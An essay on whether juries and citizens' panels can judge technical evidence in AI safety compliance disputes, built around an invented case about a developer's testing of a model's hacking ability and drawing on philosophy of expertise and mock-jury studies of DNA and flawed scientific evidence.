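# Can juries and citizens' panels judge technical evidence about AI compliance?

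## What a lay panel would have to decide about AI compliance

Companies that develop advanced AI have a growing number of safety obligations. Some come from statutes and some from contracts. Many come from the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published documents that set out which dangerous abilities a developer tests its models for and what safeguards each result triggers. California's AI law turns some of these promises into legal duties. A compliance dispute arises when somebody alleges that a developer, an AI system or a chip has fallen short of an obligation, and some person or body then has to hear the evidence and settle it. That body may well consist of people with no technical training. American courts hand disputed facts to juries, and governments in several countries have put technical questions to groups of citizens. Here, "lay panel" means any group of non-specialists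 who hear evidence, discuss it and give a joint answer.

An invented case shows what such a panel would face. A developer promises in its safety framework to test whether every new model can break into computer systems, and to add stricter safeguards before release if the model completes more than half of a set of hacking exercises. A new model completes 41% of them and goes on sale without the stricter safeguards. Two months later, criminals use it to get into a hospital's network. The state sues, and its expert testifies that the model would have completed 60% if the testers had given it ordinary hacking tools and more than one attempt at each exercise. The developer's head of testing replies that the framework mentions neither tools nor repeat attempts.

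A lay panel would have to answer four questions. The first is what the obligation requires, such as whether a promise to test a model includes testing it with the tools an attacker would have. The second is what the company did, including which version it tested, when, and who saw the result before the release. The third is what the technical evidence shows about the model's real ability, and the fourth is whether the company did enough. Lay people regularly read promises as an ordinary reader would, and juries normally work out who knew what and when. Estimating what a model would have scored under better testing is a specialist's job. Whether the company did enough depends on the answers to the first three questions and on a view about how much risk a business may impose on strangers.

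The evidence is just as varied. Test scores, such as the 41%, mean little until someone explains the test setup. Incident logs record what a system did in use and when staff noticed. Internal messages show what people in the company believed at the time. Outside auditors may have written a report, though its value depends on what the company let them see. If the dispute concerns hardware, there may be chip records, including attestations, which are cryptographically signed statements by a chip about its identity, software or state. A juror can understand a message saying "we should rerun this before launch" without help, but would need an expert to explain what an attestation's signature covers and how someone might fake one.

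### Who sits, who testifies and whether the answer binds

The most familiar lay panel is the trial jury. A court summons its members from the local population, and the judge and the lawyers dismiss some of them. Each side picks and pays the experts who testify for it. The verdict binds the parties unless a judge or a higher court sets it aside. An advisory jury hears the same kind of evidence, but the judge may adopt or reject its verdict. In a bench trial, the judge decides everything without a jury.

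Outside the courts, a consensus conference brings together about fifteen citizens to study a technology, question experts in public and write a joint advisory report. The organisers recruit the citizens, who usually have a say in which experts they question. A citizens' assembly is larger, and its members are chosen by lottery so that they mirror the population. Its organisers choose most of the experts. Its recommendations usually have no legal force, though a government may promise beforehand to respond to them. The science court, a proposed hearing on disputed technical facts, would not be a lay panel in its original form because its judges would be neutral experts.

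Trials are the only setting where the people with the most to gain or lose choose the experts, so a jury is likely to hear two specialists who flatly disagree. American federal judges do screen these experts. *Expertise on Trial* (Dillon, 2018) explains that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified specialist give opinions, which ordinary witnesses mostly may not do, if the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably. The bar for qualifying as a specialist is low, but some witnesses fail to meet it. One appeals court held that a man who knew about bicycle races on paved roads could not testify about the standard of care in mountain-bike races. A machine-learning professor who has never run a hacking test might face the same objection.

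### Hand's objection

In 1901 Learned Hand, then a young lawyer and later a prominent US judge, asked how a jury can judge between two statements that each rest on an experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Writers on the subject still quote the question, including Hans (2025) in *Juries Judging Science*, a review of research on jurors and scientific evidence. Hand argued that courts call experts precisely because jurors are "incompetent for such a task". The hacking case would not have needed either expert if the jurors had known enough to say whether 41% or 60% was the more accurate figure.

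Ten years later, as a federal judge, Hand was still complaining in a patent case about the lack of "unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance". The law's usual answer is that jurors can tell which witness is credible. Saks (2023) calls that "more of an illusion than a solution", because jurors can check an expert only if they already have the knowledge the court called the expert to supply.

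A panel can either learn enough to judge the evidence itself or decide which expert to trust. The first is less hopeless than Hand made it sound, because a panel needs to understand only as much as the decision requires. Anyone can grasp that testing a model without tools may understate what it can do. It is harder to judge whether the state's expert ran the second test properly. In nearly every technical dispute, the panel eventually has to decide which expert to trust, because it reaches evidence that, in the words of one participant in a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *The Age of Expert Testimony* (2002), "can only be deferred to".

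### Judging whom to trust

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five cues a novice can use when two experts disagree: the arguments the experts make, the agreement of other experts, the credentials and ratings that others have given them, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. None requires the novice to become an expert, though Goldman acknowledges that some are weak.

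Much of what an expert says is "esoteric", meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true. But a novice can watch how the experts argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never answers the rebuttals, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a polished speaker can seem more expert than they are, and that coached witnesses are very polished. The sign is weaker still when the company employs most of the experts. Its head of testing has worked with the model for a year and has seen all the results. An outsider who has seen a fraction of them may have no answer because they lacked access, and the jury will assume they don't know the subject.

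Agreement among experts is the cue that an employer can most easily distort, and Goldman shows why with some simple probability. Let H be the disputed claim, say that the company's test was sound. If expert X believes H, the listener should ask how likely X would be to believe it if it were true, compared with how likely X would be to believe it if it were false. The ratio of the two measures how strongly X's belief supports H. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the ratio becomes:

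[P(X believes H | H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H)] ÷ [P(X believes H | not H) × P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

If Y simply adopts X's opinions, both of the terms for Y equal 1, and the ratio doesn't change. The terms also cancel if Y goes along with X only 80% or 40% of the time, as long as Y does so equally often whether H is true or false. Suppose X would call the test sound nine times in ten when it was sound and three times in ten when it was not, a ratio of 3. If a second expert who is just as reliable and works independently also calls it sound, the ratio rises to 9. If ten colleagues call it sound because they take X's word for it, the ratio stays at 3.

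Ten employees who used the same data and report to the same manager may be close to that last case. But Goldman requires only partial independence, so their agreement can still count as evidence. For example, a colleague who looked for flaws in X's work, and would have reported any, adds some support. The panel could therefore usefully ask each company witness whether they reran the test or only read the report.

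Credentials are a worse guide to whether a company's test was sound. They reflect what other experts thought of a person's training, and a company that hires the best-trained people in a small field will have the best credentials on its side in court even if its test was flawed.

Interests are easier for a lay person to see. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of that gap may come from which drugs the companies chose to study, but it is large enough to justify suspicion. In the hacking case, this cue counts against nearly every company witness. A panel can use it to decide how much to discount their testimony, but not whether the true figure is 41% or 60%. Outsiders can have interests too. The workshop report points out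 that a witness with no money at stake may still want to defend a pet theory, or to create demand for research they would take part in.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because time can turn an esoteric claim into one that anybody can check. Only astronomers can predict an eclipse, for example, but anyone can see whether it happens. Some claims about AI can be checked in the same way. If a tester said that a model could not do something and the incident log later shows the model doing it, the tester was plainly wrong. Goldman concedes that jurors cannot collect such records themselves, so a lawyer has to put them in evidence, and the forecasts that company staff made about earlier models are likely to be in the company's own files.

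The legal scholar Scott Brewer took a much harsher view in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998). He asks the reader to imagine that two groups of mathematicians disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and that a dozen non-mathematicians listen to both groups and settle the matter. Few people would trust the result, and Brewer thinks courts do something disturbingly close to this. He argues that a person must understand the aims and methods of science to choose between competing scientists for good reasons, and that non-expert judges and jurors lack that understanding, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls a choice made this way "epistemically arbitrary" because the chooser has no adequate reason to think it is correct. In his view, verdicts that depend heavily on such a choice are often arbitrary too, and an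 arbitrary verdict is not legally justified, because the rule of law includes a norm of "intellectual due process" that forbids a court to reason arbitrarily about the people it judges.

Brewer's argument depends on whether a novice's choice between experts is really arbitrary. Goldman replies that a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to think that one expert's reasons are better than another's. That seems right in principle, and it makes Brewer's conclusion too sweeping. But Brewer's worry is most serious where one side employs most of the experts, because choosing by credentials and reputation then comes close to choosing the side that employs them. The worry applies to judges as much as to juries, so it doesn't support a bench trial either.

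The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more hopeful. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Anderson argues that lay people mostly decide what to believe by deciding whom to believe, and that anyone with a high-school education and a web browser can do this competently. They can rank a speaker's expertise, from people with no training, through scientists in other fields, up to researchers whose work their peers build on. They can look for signs of dishonesty, such as conflicts of interest or quotations out of context, and notice when a speaker dodges peer review or keeps repeating a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. They can also check whether the trustworthy experts agree. Anderson's example is climate change, where a few minutes of searching turned up a survey of the scientific literature in which 75% of papers endorsed or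 assumed human-caused warming, 25% took no position and none rejected it.

The climate case is easier for lay people to judge because it has thousands of researchers, a published literature and official summaries. A juror in the hacking case would have none of these for one company's test of one model, and could not search the web, because courts forbid jurors to do their own research. Jurors could still look for Anderson's signs of evasion, and cross-examination would help them, since it forces a witness to answer a criticism or visibly fail to. One sign is refusing to share data "for no good reason", but the company will say that publishing its hacking exercises would help hackers, and sometimes that will be true.

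Anderson advises suspending judgment where no consensus exists. A citizens' assembly can in effect do that by recommending more study. A jury has to return a verdict, and if it cannot make up its mind, the side with the burden of proof loses, which in the invented case is the state. A company that kept the crucial tests in-house would then gain from the jury's uncertainty, except to the extent that pre-trial disclosure gave outside experts the results. When a study that would settle the question does not exist, a scientist at the workshop suggested asking whether nobody could have done it or whether somebody could have and did not. Lay people can follow that inquiry, and the answer bears directly on whether the company did enough.

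The law professor Edward Cheng (2022) proposes in *The Consensus Rule* that courts stop asking lay people to choose between experts or make expert judgments, and look instead to what the relevant expert community believes. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, describes this as replacing the question "does X cause Y?" with "do the experts believe that X causes Y?", which Cheng thinks a lay person can answer reliably. Evans would rather have judges apply this reasoning before trial, when they decide which experts may testify and how much weight the testimony deserves. Experts have no shared view on whether the invented model's true score was 41% or 60%, but they may well have one on whether competent testers give a model tools before concluding that it cannot hack, and that might be enough to decide the case.

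### Measuring whether a panel judged well

These arguments are about what lay people could know in principle. Researchers have also tried to measure how well panels do in practice, using four main methods.

One way to assess lay panels is to test their comprehension. Researchers run a mock trial, in which people hear a staged or written case and give a verdict, and then ask them questions about the evidence. Hans and several collaborators tested mock jurors before and after they deliberated, which showed what they had learned from the discussion. The scores are easy to compare, but they don't show whether people decide well. Hans reports a trade-secrets trial in which the chemistry seemed to mystify the jurors, yet all but one of them leaned towards a verdict that the scholar who studied the case found "eminently sensible". Conversely, people who understand the evidence may still interpret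 it in favour of the side they already prefer.

Another measure is sensitivity, which means giving strong evidence more weight than weak evidence. Researchers show some mock jurors a sound study and others a flawed one, and see whether the verdicts differ. This is closer to what a compliance dispute needs, because it separates the ability to tell strong evidence from weak from general trust or suspicion. A panel that doubted every company witness equally would score zero. The weakness of this measure is that the experimenters plant the flaw and decide how bad it is. They usually choose a textbook error, such as a missing control group, and people who catch that might not notice that testers had given a model too few attempts.

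The oldest way to measure a jury's judgment is to compare it with a professional's. For *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel asked trial judges how they would have decided the cases before their juries, and judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two deciders who each favoured the same side in a random 80% of cases would agree 68% of the time. Judges are also a doubtful standard for scientific questions, since Hans cites a finding that only 7.35% of federal judges took a science or technology degree. Hans still defends the comparison because the judge would decide if the jury did not. That is a fair reason when choosing between juries and judges, but the comparison can't show whether both are wrong. Comparing juries with experts would help little on matters where the experts themselves disagree.

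The most direct measure is accuracy in cases where the truth is known. An experimenter can write a case in which the defendant is guilty, or use a real one that later evidence has resolved. Such cases are unusual, though, and probably easier than the ones that reach a jury. Hans regards the lack of a single correct verdict as a central difficulty of the field. Juries hearing claims that the weedkiller Roundup caused cancer have found for the plaintiffs in some trials and for the manufacturer in others. After one verdict for a plaintiff, the judge wrote that on the scientific question "the metaphorical jury is still out". That jury only had to decide which account was more likely, and its answer may have been correct on the evidence it heard even if later research contradicts it. In the hacking case, a researcher might one day establish what the model could really do, but no later discovery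 will show whether a reasonable company would have run the test again.

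## Mock jurors faced with DNA evidence and flawed studies

Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, tested jurors before and after they deliberated, in an experiment at a courthouse in Wilmington, Delaware, in the autumn of 2003. The 480 participants had reported for jury duty on days when the court did not need them. They were paid $50 each to sit in groups of eight, watch a 70-minute film of a robbery trial, and deliberate until they agreed on a verdict or gave up. Few of them knew much about the kind of evidence the researchers had chosen, so the film had to explain it.

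In the film, a masked man robs a bank. Police find a discarded sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, an anonymous caller names Kevin Jones, and the FBI finds that the mitochondrial DNA in the hairs matches his. Mitochondrial DNA is found outside the cell's nucleus and passes only from mother to child. A laboratory can often read it from a hair that has too little nuclear DNA to test. Nuclear DNA can identify one person, but everybody in the same maternal line shares the same mitochondrial DNA, and some strangers may too. The researchers based the film on a real Connecticut prosecution. They weakened the other evidence so that the DNA would matter more, and they gave the defence an expert, which the real defendant did not have.

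The FBI's analyst testified that the sequence in the hairs appeared nowhere in a database of 5,071 white people. Counting Jones himself, that made 1 in 5,072, so the test would exclude more than 99.98% of white men and leave about six possible sources in the area. The defence's geneticist used the same database but also counted nine sequences that differed from the one in the hairs at a single position. Some people carry two versions of their mitochondrial DNA, called heteroplasmy, so the FBI does not rule a suspect out over a single difference, and the test would not have cleared those nine people either. That made 10 in 5,072, or 57 possible sources. The prosecutor told the jury to ignore this because Jones showed no heteroplasmy. That was a bad argument, because the point was how many other men the test would have failed to clear. Both sides in a dispute about an AI test can easily accept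 the raw results and disagree in the same way about what to count.

### What the jurors understood

The jurors answered a set of questions after the film and most of them again after deliberating. Dann, Hans and Kaye (2004), in *Testing the Effects of Selected Jury Trial Innovations on Juror Comprehension*, list the answers, including these:

| Statement | Correct before discussion | Correct after discussion |
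|---|---|---|
| Nuclear DNA is better than mitochondrial DNA at proving identity (true) | 89% | 89% |
| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| The laboratory compares about 600 positions (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| Mitochondria are inside the cell's nucleus (false) | 70% | 67% |
| The evidence excludes at least 99% of the population (true) | 69% | 69% |
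| The evidence is completely irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| The evidence shows about a 1% chance that someone else committed the crime (false) | 43% | 32% |

Most jurors got the plain facts right, especially the ones that both sides had repeated. They also drew a simple inference that no lawyer or expert in the film explained. Jones mentions a half-brother who lives nearby. This man could not have been the source of the hairs because he has the same father as Jones but a different mother. Nearly every jury brought him up, and after deliberation 90% of the jurors correctly ruled him out.

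Jurors had more trouble with heteroplasmy. After deliberating, 65% agreed that it still mattered to the calculation, which was the defence expert's point. But the transcripts show that in several juries, somebody repeated the prosecutor's bad argument and others agreed. One juror said that Jones's lack of heteroplasmy "kind of washes away a lot of the defense case". People can evidently answer a question about a technical point correctly yet ignore the point when they discuss the verdict.

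Some of the jurors' doubts had little to do with the testimony. Before the film, 64% called DNA evidence in general "extremely reliable". Afterwards, only 35% thought the mitochondrial evidence even "very" reliable, and about a quarter thought contamination at least somewhat likely, although the defence never argued that it had happened. Hans and colleagues suspect that jurors rated the mitochondrial evidence lower because they compared it with nuclear DNA, which they knew from the news and television.

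Discussion raised the average score on eight factual questions from 5.6 to 5.8. Most of the gain came on facts that one juror could have remembered and told the others, such as the number of positions compared. Jurors with more schooling and more science and mathematics courses scored higher before and after discussion, while those with more reservations about science scored lower. Hans and colleagues report who scored highest but not who gained most from discussion, and the average gain was small. When Dann and colleagues added the two questions about percentages to the scale, the benefit of discussion disappeared.

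The link with education raises the old idea of a "blue-ribbon" jury of graduates or people with special training. Hans and colleagues think that such a jury might find facts more accurately in some complex cases but would lose the advantages of a diverse one. In the mock trial, for example, nonwhite jurors worried more about contamination than white jurors did, which the researchers connect with the history of scientific abuse of minorities. A company whose laboratory produced the evidence would probably prefer a jury without people who have such worries, and that seems to me a reason to keep them.

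### Two ways to misread a match

The last two rows of the table concern well-known mistakes about probability, and one example shows both. Suppose 10,001 men could have left a hair at a crime scene and one of them did. The hair has a DNA type that 1% of men share. The test will match the man who left it and, by chance, about 100 of the other 10,000. Police test one man, and he matches.

The prosecutor's fallacy is to infer from an innocent man's 1% chance of matching that a man who matches has only a 1% chance of being innocent. He is one of about 101 men who match, so if nothing else points to him, the chance that he left the hair is about 1%. The defence lawyer's fallacy is to conclude that the match is worthless because 100 other men would match too. But the test has narrowed the possible sources from 10,001 men to about 101, ruling out about 99% of the alternatives.

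The correct calculation starts from the other evidence. If the test never misses the right man, then:

odds that he left the hair, after the match = odds before the match ÷ probability that a random innocent man would match

With no other evidence, the odds against his having left the hair are 10,000 to 1 before the match and 100 to 1 after it. But if a scar and a roll of cash had already made the odds even, the match raises them to 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100 to 1 in favour, and the chance that somebody else left the hair really is about 1%.

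It is hard to count how many jurors commit the prosecutor's fallacy, because a juror can reach the same figure legitimately. In *Statistics in the Jury Box*, Kaye, Hans and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the fallacy from legitimate reasoning. Among jurors who accepted that the test excluded at least 99% of people, 55% also accepted that there was about a 1% chance that someone else was guilty. Among those who did not accept the 99% figure, 39% still accepted the 1% figure, so they must have reached it some other way. The 16-point gap is a rough estimate of how many committed the fallacy, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, which Kaye and colleagues call a big "if".

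The jurors who committed the fallacy did so without encouragement from the prosecutor. The National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) says the prosecutor argued for it, but the script that Kaye and colleagues print contains no such argument, and they say they left it out on purpose. The share of correct answers fell from 43% to 32% after the jurors deliberated. That may be a little less bad than it looks, because the average juror's estimate of the chance that Jones was guilty also rose during deliberation, from 69% to 75%, and a juror who is surer of his guilt has more reason to think that it was nobody else.

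The defence lawyer in the film argued the opposite fallacy, and 40% of jurors agreed that the DNA evidence was completely irrelevant. Few of them said so in the jury room. More often they said there was a reasonable doubt because 57 men could have left the hairs, which is a legitimate argument in a criminal case. The results gave little support to the worry that jurors would defer to a figure like 99.98%. Of the 60 juries, 26 acquitted Jones, 20 convicted him and 14 could not agree.

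Verdicts also depended on how sure jurors needed to be. Kaye and colleagues fitted a curve to the jurors' votes and their stated probabilities of guilt, and found that after deliberation a juror became more likely than not to convict at a probability of about 76%, though 59% or 96% would also be plausible given the data. Two jurors could therefore understand the DNA evidence equally well and vote differently. In a civil suit over an AI test, jurors would normally have to decide only which side is more likely to be right, so lingering doubt would protect the defendant less.

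### The same number in different words

The way an expert words a probability affects how people interpret it. In one earlier experiment that Kaye and colleagues describe, 22% of people committed the prosecutor's fallacy when they heard that there was a 2% chance that the defendant's hair would be indistinguishable from the sample if he were innocent. Only 5% did when they heard that 2% of people have such hair, which would be about 20,000 people in a city of a million. The second wording reminds listeners that the hair could have come from someone else. In another experiment, people who heard how many true and false matches to expect came closer to the right answer than people who heard only probabilities.

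Counting hurts the side that relies on the match, because a single defendant looks less suspicious in a crowd of 20,000. Kaye and colleagues suggest that prosecutors could answer with a table showing how the match changes a range of starting odds. That seems fairer than letting each side pick its favourite format. In an AI case, a developer might testify that a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests, while a state's expert testifies that it lets through a thousand in every million. These figures are equivalent, but a panel that hears only one will get a different impression from a panel that hears both.

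Most of the earlier DNA studies also found that people adjust their estimates too little when they hear a match statistic. If other evidence has made the odds two to one and the chance of a random match is 2%, Bayes' theorem gives 100 to 1, and most people say something lower. Some of that caution may be sensible, because the calculation leaves out laboratory error unless someone adds it, and jurors may be allowing for mistakes that the expert did not mention.

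### Notes, questions and checklists

The Wilmington study also tested four aids, with ten juries in each of six groups. One group had no aids, and another could take notes. Three more groups could take notes and do one other thing: put questions to an outside DNA expert through the judge, work through a checklist, or use a notebook containing the experts' slides, a glossary and the checklist. The last group had all four aids.

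Jurors liked the aids and said they helped, but the test scores only partly support this. None of the aided groups did significantly better than the juries with no help. Juries with a checklist or notebook did better than juries that had only notes, though the difference was small and appeared only after deliberation. Jurors who said they had used the checklist or notebook also outscored those who had not, even after allowing for education. Notes and questions made no measurable difference, and only 22% of the jurors who could ask a question did so. I would not give these results much weight, because the researchers compared the groups in several ways and the most obvious comparison, between help and no help, showed no significant difference. Dann and colleagues point out that notes may matter more in a long trial than in a 70-minute film, and the same could be true of jurors' questions.

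The National Institute of Justice has published the checklist. Jurors first decide whether the sweatshirt was probably the robber's, and the list tells them that if it was not, the DNA cannot help them. They then decide whether the FBI read the sequences correctly, whether the sequences matched, and which expert correctly calculated how common the sequence is. After that, they estimate how many men in the area could have left the hairs, choosing 6, 57 or a number of their own. This breaks one frightening question into several manageable ones, but it also means that whoever drafts the list does some of the jury's reasoning in advance. Critics object that a checklist can steer a jury, though Dann and colleagues think courts can keep that risk small. In the invented hacking case from the previous section, I would expect the lawyers to argue most over whether the list should ask if the testers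 gave the model ordinary tools.

### Flaws that experimenters planted

Both experts in the robbery film were competent, and the jurors had to work out which one had counted correctly. Jurors face a different problem when an expert's research is bad and nobody in the courtroom has noticed. Judges are supposed to screen such testimony out. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court said that cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions would limit the damage from any that got through. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of the time since then testing that claim, and describes the work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

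Judges and lawyers did not seem to screen studies well. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave judges a description of a psychologist's study and varied the study's quality. The judges would have admitted the sound version 17% of the time, and the three flawed versions 11%, 17% and 24% of the time, differences too small to suggest that quality affected their decisions. When lawyers read the same materials, 95% said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, and they were as willing to challenge the sound study as the flawed ones.

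In 2009 McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez put the same kind of test to members of the public who were eligible for jury service. The mock case concerned a hostile workplace. The plaintiff's expert described an experiment on whether sexualised advertisements change how men behave towards women, and the researchers wrote four versions of it:

- In the sound version, chance decided whether each man saw sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman who did not know which he had seen then interviewed him.
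- In the version with no control group, every man saw sexualised advertisements, so there was nothing to compare the results with.
- In the version with a confound, one woman interviewed all the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and another interviewed all the rest. Any difference between the groups might have come from the interviewers.
- In the version with experimenter bias, the interviewer knew what each man had seen and could have treated him accordingly.

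The mock jurors noticed only one flaw, the missing control group. They rated the study with that flaw lower than the sound study, and its expert as less credible, but they rated the other two flawed studies about the same as the sound one. Their verdicts did not depend on which version they saw. Kovera's review counts even the missing control group among the flaws that jurors fail to recognise, which is fair if only verdicts matter but a little harsh given that the jurors rated that study lower.

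A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to spot, because anybody can ask "compared with what?" To spot the confound, a juror has to keep track of who interviewed whom and think of an explanation the expert did not offer. Even so, in an earlier experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, a missing control group affected the judgments only of jurors who scored high on a questionnaire measuring how much they enjoy hard thinking. The flaws that matter most in AI tests may be of the harder kind. For example, if a tester gives one model three attempts at each exercise and another model only one, that creates a confound that a summary chart would not show.

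Jurors who cannot judge a study may rely on other clues, though the evidence on which ones is patchy. Mock jurors in one of Kovera's experiments trusted a study more if a peer-reviewed journal had published it, but the effect did not appear in a later experiment. Listeners' own opinions also matter. Hans describes research in which law students and state judges rated studies of the death penalty more highly when the findings agreed with their views.

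### Whether the other side's expert helps

Levett and Kovera tested whether an opposing expert helps jurors spot flawed research. The second expert made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the first expert's research, but the jurors then discounted what both experts had said, whether the research was good or bad. In one of the experiments, jurors did rate the sound study above the one with no control group when the opposing expert had talked specifically about method, though the difference was only marginally significant. Because the state would have to prove its case, this general scepticism would help a developer defending a bad safety test as much as one defending a sound test.

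Jones and Kovera had more success with an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration to take jurors through the study's flaws and show why they undermined its conclusion. With that help, the jurors' decisions reflected the quality of the research. Opposing experts had failed to achieve this in the earlier experiments, so it seems to matter whether jurors can follow the criticism step by step. In the hacking case, the state's expert might show the jury one exercise that the model failed on its first attempt and then completed on its third with an ordinary tool. That should work better than telling the jury that the company's protocol was inadequate.

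Cross-examination had similarly mixed results. Austin and Kovera found that a scientifically informed cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group. In other experiments it did not help them recognise a study that measured the wrong thing, or a psychological test that gave unreliable results. Those two weaknesses are worrying for AI cases, because a score on a set of hacking exercises may not measure what the developer says it measures. The cross-examination also has to come from a lawyer who understands the science. The lawyers in Kovera's study rarely planned to mention the flaws in a study's design when cross-examining.

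Studies of forensic evidence also help show what jurors attend to when they cannot check a method. *Communicating Forensic Science* (Schweitzer, 2016) reports three experiments with two filmed trials, one about a fingerprint on a mug and one about a bite mark. In all, 876 people watched a film in groups of six to eight and deliberated, and another 904 read a two-page summary online. The testimony of the prosecution's forensic expert differed between versions of the films.

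The expert's experience did most to make the evidence credible, and whether anyone had scientifically tested the method made no overall difference. Individual jurors were more than three times as likely to vote guilty when the expert said the defendant was definitely the source as when the expert said the evidence was "consistent" with him. Schweitzer finds this troubling because experience tends to go with confidence, not accuracy. An experienced and very certain head of testing might therefore persuade a jury even if no outsider had ever checked the company's tests.

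Forensic evidence that pointed away from the defendant had little effect on jurors' first impressions, but after deliberation it counted for nearly as much as the expert's certainty, perhaps because someone in the group had noticed it and made the others consider it. When the expert conceded that identifications can be wrong, jurors found the bite-mark evidence weaker and the fingerprint evidence slightly stronger. They seem to have started with different opinions of the two methods. The same admission from an AI tester could strengthen or weaken the tester's evidence, depending on what the panel already thinks of AI companies.

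### How far to trust mock trials

Researchers can almost never watch a real criminal jury deliberate, so they use indirect methods. Ross (2024), in *Mock juries, real trials*, argues that each of these methods is open to criticism, and notes that some of the best-known recent research programmes reached opposite conclusions about how well juries perform.

Many of the criticisms concern realism. Kaye and colleagues found that the earlier DNA experiments used short written summaries instead of a trial, most left out group discussion, and several used only students. A lack of realism can hide an effect as well as create one. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* reports an online experiment with brief case summaries, in which the quality of the research did not change people's judgments of guilt. The paper warns against concluding that quality is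 irrelevant in court. The participants faced no consequences, had no one to argue with, and saw no competing evidence, and a single question about guilt may have missed small shifts. The unchanged verdicts in the planted-flaw experiments should be treated with some of the same caution.

The main argument for mock trials is that real trials cannot show how a flaw in the evidence affects jurors, because no court will try the same case twice, once with the flaw and once without. *Individual versus group decision making* reports an experiment that took the usual precautions. It used realistic testimony and a state's standard jury instructions, and lawyers checked the materials. It also varied which side presented the stronger research, so that a preference for plaintiffs would not look like a preference for good science.

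Schweitzer's study partly tests whether a cheap written experiment can stand in for an expensive filmed one, because it includes both. The expert's experience and certainty influenced mock jurors in both versions, but the written version could not show how deliberation affected jurors' response to the evidence that favoured the defendant. A short written experiment may therefore show fairly well which cues individuals pick up but be a poor guide to what a panel will do with them, especially as discussion in Wilmington helped with facts but not with percentages.

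Even the Wilmington trial was a mock trial, with volunteer jurors who knew that nobody would go to prison. Fourteen of the 60 juries, or 23%, failed to agree, compared with 2.5% in federal courts and 6.2% in large urban state courts. The researchers had made the evidence ambiguous on purpose, which may explain part of the gap. The trial also lasted only 70 minutes. Jurors who sit for weeks have much more time to learn a technical subject, but also much more testimony to keep track of.

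## Real juries in long technical trials

Jurors in a real technical trial may listen to evidence for months, with large sums or someone's liberty at stake. Most of what researchers know about them comes from questionnaires, court records and interviews after the verdict.

The largest studies compare juries with the judges who heard the same trials. Kalven and Zeisel found 78% agreement in criminal cases, based on reports by 555 judges on 3,576 trials in the 1950s. In 19% of the trials, the judge would have convicted a defendant whom the jury acquitted. The reverse happened in only 3%.

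In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, Eisenberg, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues (2005) repeated part of the earlier study with about 300 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington, DC. Judge and jury agreed in 75% of them. Agreement ranged from 64% in Washington to 89% in Phoenix, though the kinds of cases that reach trial may differ between cities. Judges were again more likely than juries to convict, mainly when the evidence was neither weak nor strong.

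If jurors were getting lost in difficult cases, agreement should fall as the evidence gets more complicated. Eisenberg and colleagues asked both the judges and the jurors to rate the complexity of each case from 1 to 7, and grouped the answers:

| Complexity of the evidence | Agreement, as judges rated the case | Agreement, as jurors rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 131 of 172 (76%) | 38 of 45 (84%) |
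| Medium | 84 of 104 (81%) | 161 of 214 (75%) |
| High | 7 of 13 (54%) | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Eisenberg and colleagues conclude that complexity explains little of the disagreement, and Hans cites two other studies that point the same way. That seems right for most felony trials, which is reassuring, but the finding is very little evidence about the hardest ones. A trial about how a company tested an AI model would belong in the bottom row, where the 54% rests on 13 trials. If the true rate in such trials were also 78%, chance would produce a result that low about one time in twenty.

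### Agreement and accuracy

A judge and a jury can agree because both are right or because both are wrong. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, works out what the agreement rate can reveal even when nobody knows the correct verdict. Suppose the judge and the jury each reach the correct verdict with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

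Excluding hung juries, judge and jury agreed in 77% of the newer cases. That gives an estimated jury accuracy of about 87%, or roughly one wrong verdict in eight.

Spencer thinks the real figure is probably lower, because the judge's and jury's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. They hear the same witnesses, and a misleading witness can fool both. Shared mistakes raise the agreement rate without making either more accurate. If a developer concealed a bad test result, for example, the judge and the jury would probably agree that the model was safe.

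Using stronger assumptions, Spencer also estimates that the judges were slightly more accurate overall but the juries were less likely to convict an innocent person. The trials were not a random sample, so these numbers are rough even for criminal cases, and they don't apply to civil ones.

Judges don't have much scientific training either. Few federal judges have science degrees, and the judges Kovera and McAuliff tested were about as willing to admit flawed studies as sound ones. Hans adds that judges rely on many of the same mental shortcuts as everybody else.

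In 1980 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that courts could refuse a jury in exceptional cases that jurors could not understand well enough to decide rationally. It reasoned that judges' experience with long cases helps them separate the issues and match the evidence to each. Cameron and Connolly (2009) note in *Complexity and the US Civil Jury*, a policy brief defending juries, that no court had applied the ruling in the 29 years since. Another appeals court had already rejected the idea, reasoning that lawyers must educate a judge about computers or economics just as they must educate jurors.

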